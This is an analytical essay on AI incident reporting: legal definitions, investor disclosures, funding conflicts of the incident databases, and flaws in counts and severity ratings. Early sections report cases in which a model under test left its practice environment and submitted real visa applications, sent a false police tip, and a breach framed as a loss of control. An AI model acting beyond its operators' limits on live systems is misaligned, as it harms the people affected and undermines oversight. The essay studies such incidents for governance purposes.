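The public learned most of the details of the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI and from outside investigators OpenAI let in. The investigators' report was useful, but it covered only 18 days, and they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had investigated the breach.

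Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 concerned a less dangerous event. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

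A regulator would presumably want to know that a model had left a test and acted on a live government system, because the next system affected might matter more. But none of California's categories plausibly covers the incident, since nobody was hurt and the model wasn't deceiving its developer. It would also be hard to call it a "serious incident" under the EU's definition. H.R. 9333 would cover the underlying flaw, but reporting would be voluntary.

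The federal government and California have both responded. The White House's AI task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Days later, three federal agencies published guidance defining a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, even if no one outside is affected. The visa forms appear to fit that definition, but the guidance is voluntary. In California, an executive order directs officials to recommend broadening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face breach.

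GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of the most serious events. The Institute for Law & AI would require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, even if no harm follows. This rule would also be easier to apply than one based on increases in catastrophic risk, because a developer can observe a model escaping a test but has to guess whether the risk has increased.

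Besides rewriting the definition, California still has to get enough information about serious incidents to the government, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers. Some of the people shaping these rules now work for organizations the rules affect. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which files them.

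### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies must already describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can be sued for misleading statements. Such disclosure can improve safety. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Their own study, from November 2026, examines whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

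They gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. Each of these falls into one of four groups:

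| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In their filings, companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as a driver-assistance crash or a chatbot's false answer, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to news media. They mentioned only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves (1.7%). When a company had already disclosed the relevant risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

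The missing disclosures don't show that companies concealed half of their AI incidents. The legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider an incident important, and one misleading image in Google Search doesn't meet that test for a company of Alphabet's size. Allmendinger and colleagues say that a missing disclosure is not a violation. They also can't see what an incident cost the company, so they can't separate financially trivial harms from those the company should have mentioned.

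Counting 50% of incidents as disclosed is also generous. An incident counts as a match if the company had mentioned the same type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A company with a long list of risks will match many incidents by chance. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures, compared with the actual 62%, so much of the apparent foresight could be boilerplate. The low rate of warnings about harms to society is much harder to explain by chance, which would have produced 29% rather than the observed 1%.

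The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies began to list many AI risks at once after the release of ChatGPT. Boilerplate may also explain some of this improvement.

The sample leaves out private companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it files no such reports. Anthropic is also missing, although it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The databases are biased towards large, English-speaking companies, so the results are too.

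The study is consistent with McGregor's argument but doesn't test it. Companies that fear lawsuits would write vague warnings and avoid describing particular events, and most do. But they would probably write much the same if they thought investors didn't care. Securities law also gives companies some reason to disclose particular events, since describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors.

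### The penalty on candour

Companies that disclose more failures look worse than those that disclose fewer, even if their systems are equally safe. Suppose two companies each have 100 failures in a year. One monitors its systems closely, finds 80 of them and publishes 60. The other finds 20 and publishes 5. A chart of incidents by company would make the first company look 12 times as dangerous as the second.

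The databases' own rules can add to the penalty for disclosure. AIID editors hedge allegations but not admissions, so entries about a candid company sound more certain than entries about one that denies the allegations. OpenAI's published estimate of suicidal planning among its users also led to an AIID entry, which a competitor that kept such an estimate private would have avoided.

Anthropic faced the same problem in October when it disclosed, besides the visa forms, that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Their criticism was reasonable, but a company that never noticed the tip, or never disclosed it, might have avoided criticism.

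Legal deadlines can have a similar effect. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company can avoid the deadline by not looking for failures. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable detection procedures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting, and that the state should make reporting less burdensome. It also notes that the developer of a model that anyone can download often can't observe what happens when others run it.

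Nobody has measured how much the penalty reduces disclosure. The penalty doesn't stop disclosure entirely, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published incidents in 2026. One study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. But such a disclosure can be a general warning to investors, which is much easier to write than an admission that a particular system failed.

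Aviation addresses under-reporting by protecting the people who report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine safety-critical industries and finds that reporting systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because the threat of a fine deters voluntary reports. Industries usually build a separate system for each purpose. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, while keeping its powers as a regulator.

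GovAI proposes testing a "safe harbour", which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties. If the protection covers only fines, companies would still fear private lawsuits, and McGregor considers that fear the main obstacle to reporting. If it covers lawsuits too, injured people could lose their claim to compensation because the company reported the incident. A narrower option would be to stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts by other means.

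Another approach is to make everyone report, so that candid companies stand out less. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may have done so partly for this reason, since a company that has already disclosed a serious incident loses little when its competitors must do the same.

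## Who pays for the databases and what they gain

Because companies and governments share so little, outsiders compile most of the public record, and somebody has to pay for their editors, software and servers. Those who pay often stand to gain from what the record contains, but that doesn't make the record wrong. It helps to keep three situations apart:

- A conflict of interest exists when a compiler, or someone who pays or advises it, would gain from some entries and lose from others.
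- An opportunity to distort exists when that person can also influence what gets recorded or how editors word it.
- A shown distortion requires evidence that someone compared the record with a fair standard and found errors that favour the interest.

The company Axis Intelligence mistakenly listed *State v. Smith* as an AI failure, which made its tracker look fuller. But it would take several such mistakes, mostly in the same direction, to suggest that the company's interest influenced what it listed.

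### The AIID's sponsors

The AIID ran for years on a tight budget until demand outgrew it. In November 2025 users downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database, and in December the hosting bill jumped. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) announced a one-year trial of corporate sponsorship, led by Trustible, which sells AI governance software. He doubts that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance, so he hopes to get lasting support from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software and services.

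McGregor offers sponsors "direct input into the development of the database", early and guaranteed access to its data, and brand partnerships. Trustible describes a more limited role in its announcement, *Trustible Leads Inaugural Sponsor Cohort for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The company promises to stay out of editorial decisions and not to influence which incidents the AIID logs or how it evaluates them.

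Both statements could be true if "development" means software features, such as better alerts. But McGregor's post lists "dataset development", which means adding and labelling new incidents, first among the things contributions pay for. A written policy on what sponsors may ask for would settle this. Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian deaths in war, publishes an ethical funding policy and the names of its funders, which include the Google News Initiative.

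Trustible's customers keep an inventory of the AI systems they use. The company will link each inventory to the AIID and alert the customer when a new incident involves a model, vendor or type of use on the list. Each alert also reminds the customer why it bought the software. In Trustible's announcement, McGregor says that incidents answer the question "why spend money on AI governance?" In his own post, he notes that companies were buying Google advertisements against searches for the AIID's web address, and suggests that they sponsor the database instead.

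Trustible therefore gains from a long list of incidents, especially ones that better governance might have prevented. A report of a company's faulty hiring model is more useful to Trustible than one of a fake celebrity video made by anonymous scammers, because few customers could have prevented the video by buying software. Trustible also has an interest in keeping its own customers out of the database, or at least in describing their incidents mildly. There is no evidence that it has acted on either interest.

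A sponsor that wanted to shape the record would have some opportunity to do so. Anonymous contributors account for 156 new incidents on the AI Incident Database's leaderboard, more than anyone except Atherton. A company could submit dozens of cases that suit its interests without the public seeing its name, though each would have to pass the editors' five questions. A sponsor with early access might also see an entry about a customer before publication and ask for changes, but it is unclear how early the access is.

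Trustible also has a commercial reason to leave the editors alone, because it is paying for data that people trust. Its co-founder Andrew Gamino-Cheong says in the announcement that the database is credible because it has kept editorial control in-house. This incentive should deter blatant interference, but it would do less to prevent a gradual, unintended shift, such as editors spending more time on corporate failures because sponsors keep asking about them.

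How much this matters depends on what share of the AIID's costs the sponsor covers, and neither McGregor's post nor Trustible's announcement gives an amount. The AIID could easily refuse a sponsor that covered 5% of its costs, but refusing one that covered half might mean losing staff. The AIID publishes its Form 990, the annual tax return of American non-profits, which shows total income. But the public version normally omits donors' names, and the return for 2026 isn't due until 2027.

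### Earlier backers and outside roles

The AIID had conflicts of interest long before Trustible arrived, and some ran opposite to Trustible's. The Partnership on AI, which launched and first hosted the database, takes money from both philanthropies and companies. The Partnership's *Our Funding* classes the corporate money as charitable contributions, separate from funds for specific projects. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Companies that build AI systems generally gain from fewer and milder incident records, and they helped to govern the Partnership.

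The Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) later took over development of the code, as its article *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* describes. DSRI belongs to UL Research Institutes, a non-profit related to UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification. Five DSRI staff members besides McGregor appear on the AIID's *About* page, so DSRI's support has probably been worth much more than free hosting.

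The AIID's board has three voting members, whose biographies are on the same page:

- Patrick Hall teaches at George Washington University, works with consultancies on fair lending and AI risk, and is a leading contributor of incident reports.
- Heather Frase heads Veraitech and advises on the testing of AI systems.
- Kristian Hammond founded a research centre at Northwestern University with funding from Underwriters Laboratories.

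AI failures create demand for all three members' work. Hall is more directly involved than Trustible in one respect, because he also submits incidents. Nobody has shown that his submissions are skewed, and excluding people like him would also exclude their expertise, since someone who had never worked on lending models might not recognise a faulty one.

McGregor has many outside roles too. He helped start DSRI, advises the MIT AI Risk Initiative, belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts and leads a project at MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. He is also a fellow at Harvard and the founding lead research engineer of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. In June 2026 he wrote that he had been consulting with researchers and governments across six continents, but he did not name them or say whether they paid him.

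People with ties to AI developers have also held posts at the AIID. Neama Dadkhahnikoo was once its volunteer executive director, and an older copy of its *About* page lists him as a non-voting board member while he was a product manager at Google Cloud. Helen Toner is now an emeritus member with no governance role. The current page still calls her a director of OpenAI, though she left that position in November 2023.

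The AIID has better safeguards than most of the other compilers. Its code is open source, according to AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow*. Its editorial rules are also public, and anyone can download the complete database. The downloads are probably the most useful of these, since someone with an old copy can find entries that have changed or disappeared. Open code helps less because editors make the important decisions. An outsider who regularly saved the AIID's public submission queue could also compare what people proposed with what the editors accepted, but none of these safeguards would reveal an incident that nobody looked for.

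### The OECD and its suppliers

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports AIM, according to the OECD. Member governments fund the OECD as a whole. They want evidence for policy, but some also run welfare, policing and tax systems that can end up in an incident database. Officials have less opportunity to protect a government because software selects the events before anyone at the OECD would normally look at them.

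AIM depends on commercial suppliers instead. Event Registry, which provides the articles, gains a prestigious customer but has no obvious stake in whether a particular crash or scam counts as an AI incident. Still, AIM can't record anything that Event Registry doesn't supply. AIM processes its data on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as the OECD notes on AIM's front page. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, whose models AIM uses to determine what counts as an incident.

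OpenAI therefore has a clear conflict of interest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative ranks it as the most frequently named developer, with 14% of incidents, ahead of Meta with 10%. OpenAI also has some opportunity to bias the record, since it trains the models. But deliberately training a model to excuse OpenAI would risk a lot for very little gain. An unintended bias is more plausible. For example, the model might have learned to describe the company's products charitably.

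The available evidence is thin and doesn't suggest favouritism. AIM's summary of the Deloitte affair blamed OpenAI's GPT-4o outright. One example can't rule out bias, but a researcher could easily test for it. They could take several hundred articles about OpenAI, replace its name and its products' names with a competitor's, run both versions through the classifier and count how often the label changed. Doing the same with articles about the competitor would show whether the labels favoured OpenAI or were merely unstable. The OECD reports no such test on its methodology page.

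The OECD's disclaimers protect the OECD more than they protect readers. Its main safeguard is that it names the models and describes each step in AIM's pipeline, so outsiders could build something close to it and test it.

### Arcola AI's interest in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits Arcola AI for the tracker's classification pipeline. In *Simon Mylius*, a Future of Life Institute researcher profile, Mylius says he founded the company to build "a real-time incident intelligence platform" that would combine data from several sources to detect emerging AI harms before they escalate. The profile lists no customers or prices, so it is unclear how much of a business Arcola has yet.

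Mylius also leads the MIT tracker. Manifund's *Simon Mylius*, his profile on the charitable funding site, gives both roles in one sentence. But his biography in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* leaves Arcola out, and OECD's *Simon Mylius* lists him under "Academia" in its expert group on AI incidents. A reader of the MIT pages can learn that Arcola runs the pipeline and that Mylius leads the tracker, but not that he co-founded Arcola. One added sentence would fix this, and it looks more like an incomplete biography than concealment, since he mentions the company freely elsewhere.

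A company that sells early warnings gains if incidents seem frequent and severe. Arcola can't add events to the tracker, but its pipeline rates their severity. Exaggerated ratings would be hard to spot, because two human reviewers in the tracker's pilot barely agreed on severity. A pipeline that rated incidents slightly too high might look no worse than a second human reviewer.

The same pilot is weak evidence against exaggeration. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative tested eight models on risk levels under the EU's AI Act, 57% of the errors understated the risk and 43% overstated it. A pipeline built to alarm people would presumably overstate risk more often than understate it. But the sample was tiny, and regulatory risk isn't the same as the severity of harm.

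The tracker also has the same conflict of interest as the OECD, but with a different developer. As of June 2026 it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two strongest models tested in the pilot. Anthropic's models therefore rate incidents that involve Anthropic. Switching to OpenAI's models would create the same conflict with OpenAI, so it would be better to have models from two or three developers label each incident, and to publish where they disagree.

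The tracker's funding is only partly public. The *About Us* page names no funders, but the pilot report says the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative paid for one contributor's work with money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Safeguards include an open licence for the data and prominent warnings about the labels. Anyone can read the AIID reports behind a rating and dispute it.

Several of these projects share people. Mylius and McGregor have each had roles at more than one. Kevin Paeth of DSRI, who helps maintain the AIID, was previously a policy consultant at the OECD's AI unit, according to a biography on Paeth's website. This overlap probably helps the projects share methods. It also means that the AIID, the OECD and MIT are not three independent authorities when they agree on what an incident is.

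### AIAAIC and reputation management

AIAAIC began as "a private, professional project", according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. BRINK News' *Charlie Pownall* describes its founder as a consultant who helps companies, organisations and individuals to "build, protect, manage and defend their reputations". Before founding his consultancy, CPC, Pownall ran digital work in Asia-Pacific for the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller and managed global communications for the advertising group WPP, according to Porchlight Books' *About Charlie Pownall*.

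A public list of AI scandals is good advertising for a reputation consultant. But a client on the list would prefer a shorter entry or none, and Pownall personally approves what goes in. He therefore has a conflict of interest and more opportunity to act on it than any AIID sponsor has. Nobody has shown that he has done so, and these profiles don't name his clients. The profiles may also be out of date, because BRINK News moved to another platform in March 2023, and he may no longer do reputation consulting.

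The catalogue entry describes the AIAAIC repository as independent of government and industry. It mentions the project's professional origins but not Pownall's consultancy. Neither the entry nor a 2024 copy of AIAAIC's spreadsheet names a funder. The spreadsheet offers premium members "(Free) access" to the restricted data, so it is unclear whether membership brings in money. Pownall's commercial work is public but not declared alongside the data.

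AIAAIC may cost very little to run. *AI Incident Monitoring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the databases as possible recipients of donations and describes AIAAIC as highly dependent on two individuals. The essay rates AIM as already well resourced and both AIAAIC and the AIID as well placed to use more money. Its author joined AIAAIC after writing it. A sponsor's withdrawal would pose little threat to a project that small, but few people would notice if one of the two individuals made a biased decision.

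### Companies that sell what they count

Some companies publish incident figures to help sell a product. Unlike a sponsor of the AIID, such a company controls both the incident count and the marketing that uses it.

CYGNVS, which sells a crisis management platform, launched a product for AI incidents in June 2026. Armilla insures AI systems, and its *Litigation Intelligence Portal* shows insurance brokers new lawsuits and model failures to help them "place the right AI coverage". CIO Influence reports on a security vendor's research lab that has a tracker scoring each AI security incident from 0 to 10.

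| Tracker | What the company sells | What it counts | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYGNVS | Crisis management software | Major incidents handled on its platform, and a set from the insurance industry | Very little, because the data are private |
| Armilla | Insurance for AI systems | Lawsuits, enforcement and model failures | Individual lawsuits, through court records |
| The security vendor's tracker | Protection for companies' AI systems | Security incidents | Individual events, if public reports exist |

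SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, in an article about CYGNVS's AI product, that more than 3,000 organisations use the company's platform and that customers manage more than 50 major incidents a week on it. That is about 2,600 incidents a year, or slightly under one for each organisation. But the AI product had only just launched, so most of those incidents were probably ordinary cyberattacks and outages rather than AI incidents.

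The company promoted the launch with a bigger claim, which appears in the title of DRJ's *CYGNVS Launches AI Incident Command Center in Face of 200% Surge*. A 200% rise is a tripling, and a tripling from 10 to 30 is much less alarming than one from 1,000 to 3,000. The definition of an incident matters just as much. CYGNVS counts biased models, data leaks, harmful fabrications by chatbots and destructive AI agents, so a firm that reclassified its old data leaks as AI incidents would report a surge without any new harm.

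CYGNVS trained the product on more than 20,000 major incidents from the insurance industry, according to Digital IT News' *CYGNVS Launches AI Incident Command Center*. This data could include incidents that the AIID misses, since insurers receive claims that never reach a newspaper. But the company advertises the data as unavailable to anyone else, so outsiders can't tell how many of the incidents involved AI or whether the selection was fair.

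The security vendor's score shows how a company's product can shape what it measures, even without dishonesty. CIO Influence lists the score's five factors as criticality, propagation, exploitability, supply chain and business impact. None of them is injury to a person, so a chatbot's role in a suicide might score low or not appear at all, while a software flaw with no victims might score high. These factors are a reasonable choice for a security tool, but the scores would mislead anyone who read them as a ranking of AI harms in general.

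Insurance start-ups use lawsuits in the same way. Y Combinator's *Klaimee insures your AI agents*, which is aimed at potential customers, reports a 137% rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2024 and 2025 just before introducing the founders of a company that covers such claims. The figure may well be right, but the seller's interest is a reason to ask for the list of cases. A company can address most of the concern about bias by publishing that list.

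### Vendors and a federal database

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detection software, supported requiring companies to disclose AI incidents. He argued that customers often learn of a cybersecurity breach only when their data turns up for sale, and that a duty to disclose would push suppliers to fix problems earlier.

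A disclosure rule would probably help his business, because companies would have to detect deepfake fraud in order to report it. The article doesn't report that he has lobbied Congress for one. His argument doesn't depend on his commercial interest, though. The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a federal database with mandatory reports of the most serious incidents and voluntary reports of near misses. The Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which don't sell deepfake detection, have also supported the idea.

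Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is the main critic in the article. He warns that broad requirements would burden developers, produce information of little use and invite lawsuits, and he would prefer to collect only critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The Future Society's Caroline Jeanmarie disagrees about the lawsuits. She says a company that took part in shared monitoring and acted on the reports would have evidence that it behaved reasonably. But a company that read the reports and did nothing would be in a worse position than if it had never seen them.

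A federal database wouldn't benefit every vendor. CYGNVS's exclusive data would be worth less if the government published similar data, and the AIID might lose users and sponsors. McGregor still supports government collection of incident data. He told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame the most responsible AI companies for harm that the least responsible one causes.

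### Motives other than money

Campaigners gain from records that support their cause. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) set out a classification for AIAAIC in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. Their aims include to "strengthen the armoury of journalists, investigators and auditors" and to give civil society more power. They also observe that existing harm taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases, which presumably applies to their own taxonomy too.

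The people who design a taxonomy influence which harms are easy to count, because harms without their own category are grouped under "other". AIAAIC's taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. Abercrombie and colleagues describe safeguards that many commercial trackers lack, such as open recruitment of more than 25 volunteers, outside experts and repeated tests on real entries. One of the paper's 16 authors works at a Volkswagen research lab, though the volunteers took part in a personal capacity. The open process makes it less likely that one person's agenda prevailed, but people who volunteer to classify AI harms probably already think such harms deserve more attention.

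Plaintiffs' lawyers gain from entries that name a defendant with money and from records of earlier incidents that suggest the defendant knew of a danger. They also have an unusually direct way to shape entries, because they write the complaints that AIID editors rank among the best sources.

Academics want citations and press coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page advertises more than 360 citations, 370,000 website users and 20 media mentions. A chart of rising harm attracts more citations and coverage than a flat one, but researchers can also earn them by publishing papers on a database's faults. Damien Charlotin has both an academic interest in his court list and a commercial one, through his citation checker.

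Foundations and public bodies that fund AI safety work have their own priorities. According to the Future of Life Institute profile, Mylius was technical lead of a project, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, to find early signs of scheming by AI systems. Such funding produces data on dangers that the press might overlook. It may also lead researchers to look much harder for a scheming model than for a faulty benefits calculation, and a later count could reflect that difference in effort.

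AI developers gain when a record blames a user, names no developer or describes a competitor. They can benefit without influence over a database because they choose what evidence to release. If OpenAI or Meta denies that its model was involved, an editor usually can't check. Developers probably have more opportunity to shape the record than Trustible does, and that opportunity doesn't appear in the AIID's accounts.

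### How to test for distortion

Nobody appears to have shown that a funder distorted any of these databases, or published an audit that could detect it. An audit of the AIID could compare entries from the year before the sponsorship scheme with entries from the year after. Reviewers who don't know the entries' dates would sort the incidents into those that governance software might have prevented, such as a company's faulty chatbot, and those it couldn't, such as a stranger's deepfake. A jump in the preventable share after January 2026 would be a warning sign.

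It wouldn't be proof, because companies also deployed more AI agents in 2026, and the AIID published a new editorial guide. The auditor would therefore need to check whether the preventable share also rose in a database without the sponsor, such as AIAAIC. AIM would be a poorer choice because its intake has changed so much.

Even then, the audit would detect only a large shift. At its mid-2026 pace, the AIID adds about 590 entries a year. If each database had 590 entries in each year and 40% were initially preventable, the AIID's share would have to rise by about eight percentage points more than the other database's before chance became an unlikely explanation. Labelling errors would make a shift harder to detect. If reviewers classified 80% of each kind of incident correctly, a real rise of ten points would look like six, and the audit would probably miss it.

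Examining the editors' decisions would be a better test. The AIID could give an auditor a random sample of the submissions it accepted and rejected before and after January 2026, with the dates and submitters removed. Independent reviewers would apply the five published questions to each submission. If the editors were more lenient than the reviewers towards incidents that suit sponsors, but only after the scheme began, the growth of AI use couldn't explain the difference.

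Neither method would show whether sponsors' customers get gentler treatment, because outsiders don't know who the customers are. Trustible promises to keep customer information confidential, so an auditor would have to see its customer list under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then check whether the AIID rejected incidents involving those companies more often than other incidents, or softened them more in later edits.

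A full year of sponsored data won't exist until late January 2027. Anyone who wants to run the audit has reason to be saving copies of the submission queue already, because the finished database may omit proposals that editors rejected.

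## What counts, rates and trends can show

Even if an audit found no trace of a sponsor's influence, the number of entries in a database wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. That number depends on three things at once:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × capture rate

The capture rate is the share of real events that end up in the database. Abraham and colleagues name the same three influences and point out that any of them could cause a rise in reports.

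Suppose a database records 100 incidents involving one kind of chatbot in the first year and 250 in the second. Meanwhile, the editors get better at finding cases, capturing 10% of events instead of 5%, and people use the chatbot three times as much.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 250 | +150% |
| Capture rate | 5% | 10% | Doubled |
| Harmful events | 2,000 | 2,500 | +25% |
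| Uses | 1 million | 3 million | Tripled |
| Harmful events per 1,000 uses | 2.0 | 0.83 | −58% |

The count of recorded incidents rises by 150% and the number of harmful events by 25%, while the risk per use falls by 58%. The rise in harmful events matters most to a regulator who has to deal with the victims, and the fall in risk per use matters most to someone deciding whether to use the chatbot.

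These results depend heavily on the capture rate, which researchers have rarely measured. If it had stayed at 5%, the 250 entries in the second year would represent 5,000 events, and the risk per use would have fallen by only 17%. If it had dropped to 4%, the same 250 entries would represent 6,250 events, and the risk per use would have risen by 4%.

The formula works for only one kind of event at a time, because editors are much more likely to learn of a robotaxi crash than of an unfair loan decision. It also assumes that every entry describes one real event and that no event has two entries. Neither is true of AIM, so its total needs correcting first. A count of entries that meet both assumptions is still useful as a minimum, since 250 such entries mean at least 250 events, whatever the capture rate.

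### Counts by company

The MIT tracker lists OpenAI as a developer in 14% of incidents and Meta in 10%. To rank companies by safety, a researcher would have to divide each company's incidents by how much its products are used, but use has no common unit. Chatbot conversations, posts ranked by software in a social media feed and miles travelled in driverless cars can't be added together. A company with many kinds of product also has more ways to appear in the database than a company with one.

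The way editors tag companies causes further problems. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may come from a broad range of products, from past overtagging or from a later cleanup. They list several things that can change a company's total without any new incident:

- Older entries sometimes have a product in the field for the developer. Moving the product to its proper field and tagging the company instead raises the company's count.
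- One company may have two tags because of a spelling variant or a former name. If one tag has 30 incidents and the other 12, merging them produces a company with up to 42 overnight.
- Editors are not supposed to merge a parent company with its subsidiaries. A ranking therefore depends on whether the reader adds Waymo's incidents to Google's, since Alphabet owns both.

Editors also have instructions not to guess who developed a system from a developer's popularity or the style of an output. This rule is sensible, but it means a company's total partly reflects how often users, courts and reporters name its product. If people who use ChatGPT tend to name it, while users of a free downloadable model say only "AI", OpenAI's share will be too high.

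Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and explain the bias in coverage. Data on driverless taxis come closest to meeting that standard, because American regulators require crash reports and California also collects the miles driven. A fair ranking would still use the regulators' crash reports rather than entries in the AI Incident Database.

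### Severity scores

Counting a wrongly suspended account and a death as one incident each is crude, so the MIT tracker rates the severity of each incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method as of April 2025. The software sent each incident to a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The first time, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the incident to risk categories. The second time, it saw only the structured list of harms and rated each one. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings.

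The model also writes a short justification for each decision, so a reader can see why a rating is wrong. The scale covered ten kinds of harm at the time, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Each kind has five levels. The lowest, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a chart of negligible physical harm includes incidents in which nobody was at physical risk. The levels are also relative to each kind of harm, so a "severe" loss of privacy is not equivalent to a "severe" injury.

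Spot-checks suggested that the software's rating was one or two levels away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, and further away for a few. In the tracker's later pilot, two human reviewers scored only 0.31 for agreement. The two results may be compatible, even though the first sounds much better, because the score counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each give the lowest rating to 80% of incidents and the next one up to the other 20%, without reading anything. They will agree 68% of the time by chance. If two careful reviewers who use the ratings in the same proportions agree 78% of the time, they are 10 points above chance out of a possible 32, which is a score of 0.31. The initiative's claim that its software agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other could therefore be true even if the ratings are unreliable.

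Errors of this size matter most for the rarest ratings. Suppose 16 of 1,600 incidents were truly severe, and the software mislabelled 2% of the others as severe. That would add about 32 false cases, so at least two-thirds of the incidents labelled severe would be wrong. A person could correct these labels in a day or two by reading the 48 or so entries labelled severe.

Mylius called the tracker's trends "illustrative", and the initiative now calls them "indicative" and advises readers to check them with further analysis. A trend could also come from a change in the model that rates the incidents, because the 2025 software always used the latest version of Claude Sonnet. To rule that out, the initiative would have to rate old and new incidents with the same version.

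A severity score can mislead when researchers use it to measure something it wasn't designed for, as a study by Abraham and colleagues shows. They weighted 75 incidents involving self-driving or driver-assistance systems by their rated impact on national security, with 1 point for negligible, 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. The weighted total rose slightly over time (p = 0.078), which they took as a hint that incidents might be getting more serious. No incident was rated severe, though the 75 included the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018. All the incidents together totaled 180 points, so rating those two crashes severe would have added almost 100 points to the first half of the period and probably removed the upward trend. The researchers acknowledge that the rating doesn't measure physical harm.

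### Corrections for delay, use and attention

The same study makes the most ambitious attempt to correct the AIID's counts. It borrows from public health, where officials have to act on case numbers that arrive late and miss many of the sick. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how long incidents usually take to reach the database, and scale up the recent months. If 80% of incidents normally arrive within three months, then 8 entries from three months ago become 10.
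2. Divide by a measure of use.
3. Use the volume of Google searches to remove changes that come only from public attention.
4. Assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", according to how high the corrected figure is and whether it is rising.

The first step can correct only for incidents the database eventually records. It also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, which stops being true when editors go back to look for old cases.

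For autonomous vehicles, the researchers could test the result against California's mandatory collision reports. They assigned phases to the AIID's series and to the official one, and the two matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so at most 46% of months could have matched. Even in months when the AIID had entries, only about a third of the phases agreed. The researchers concluded that the method could not recover the official pattern from the AIID alone.

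They did not use search data to correct the vehicle series because they assumed that bursts of press coverage don't systematically bias it. In their appendix, however, they attribute the AIID's slight rise after Cruise suspended its robotaxis to a spike in media coverage. Cruise's collisions had almost stopped by then, which suggests that the assumption is wrong.

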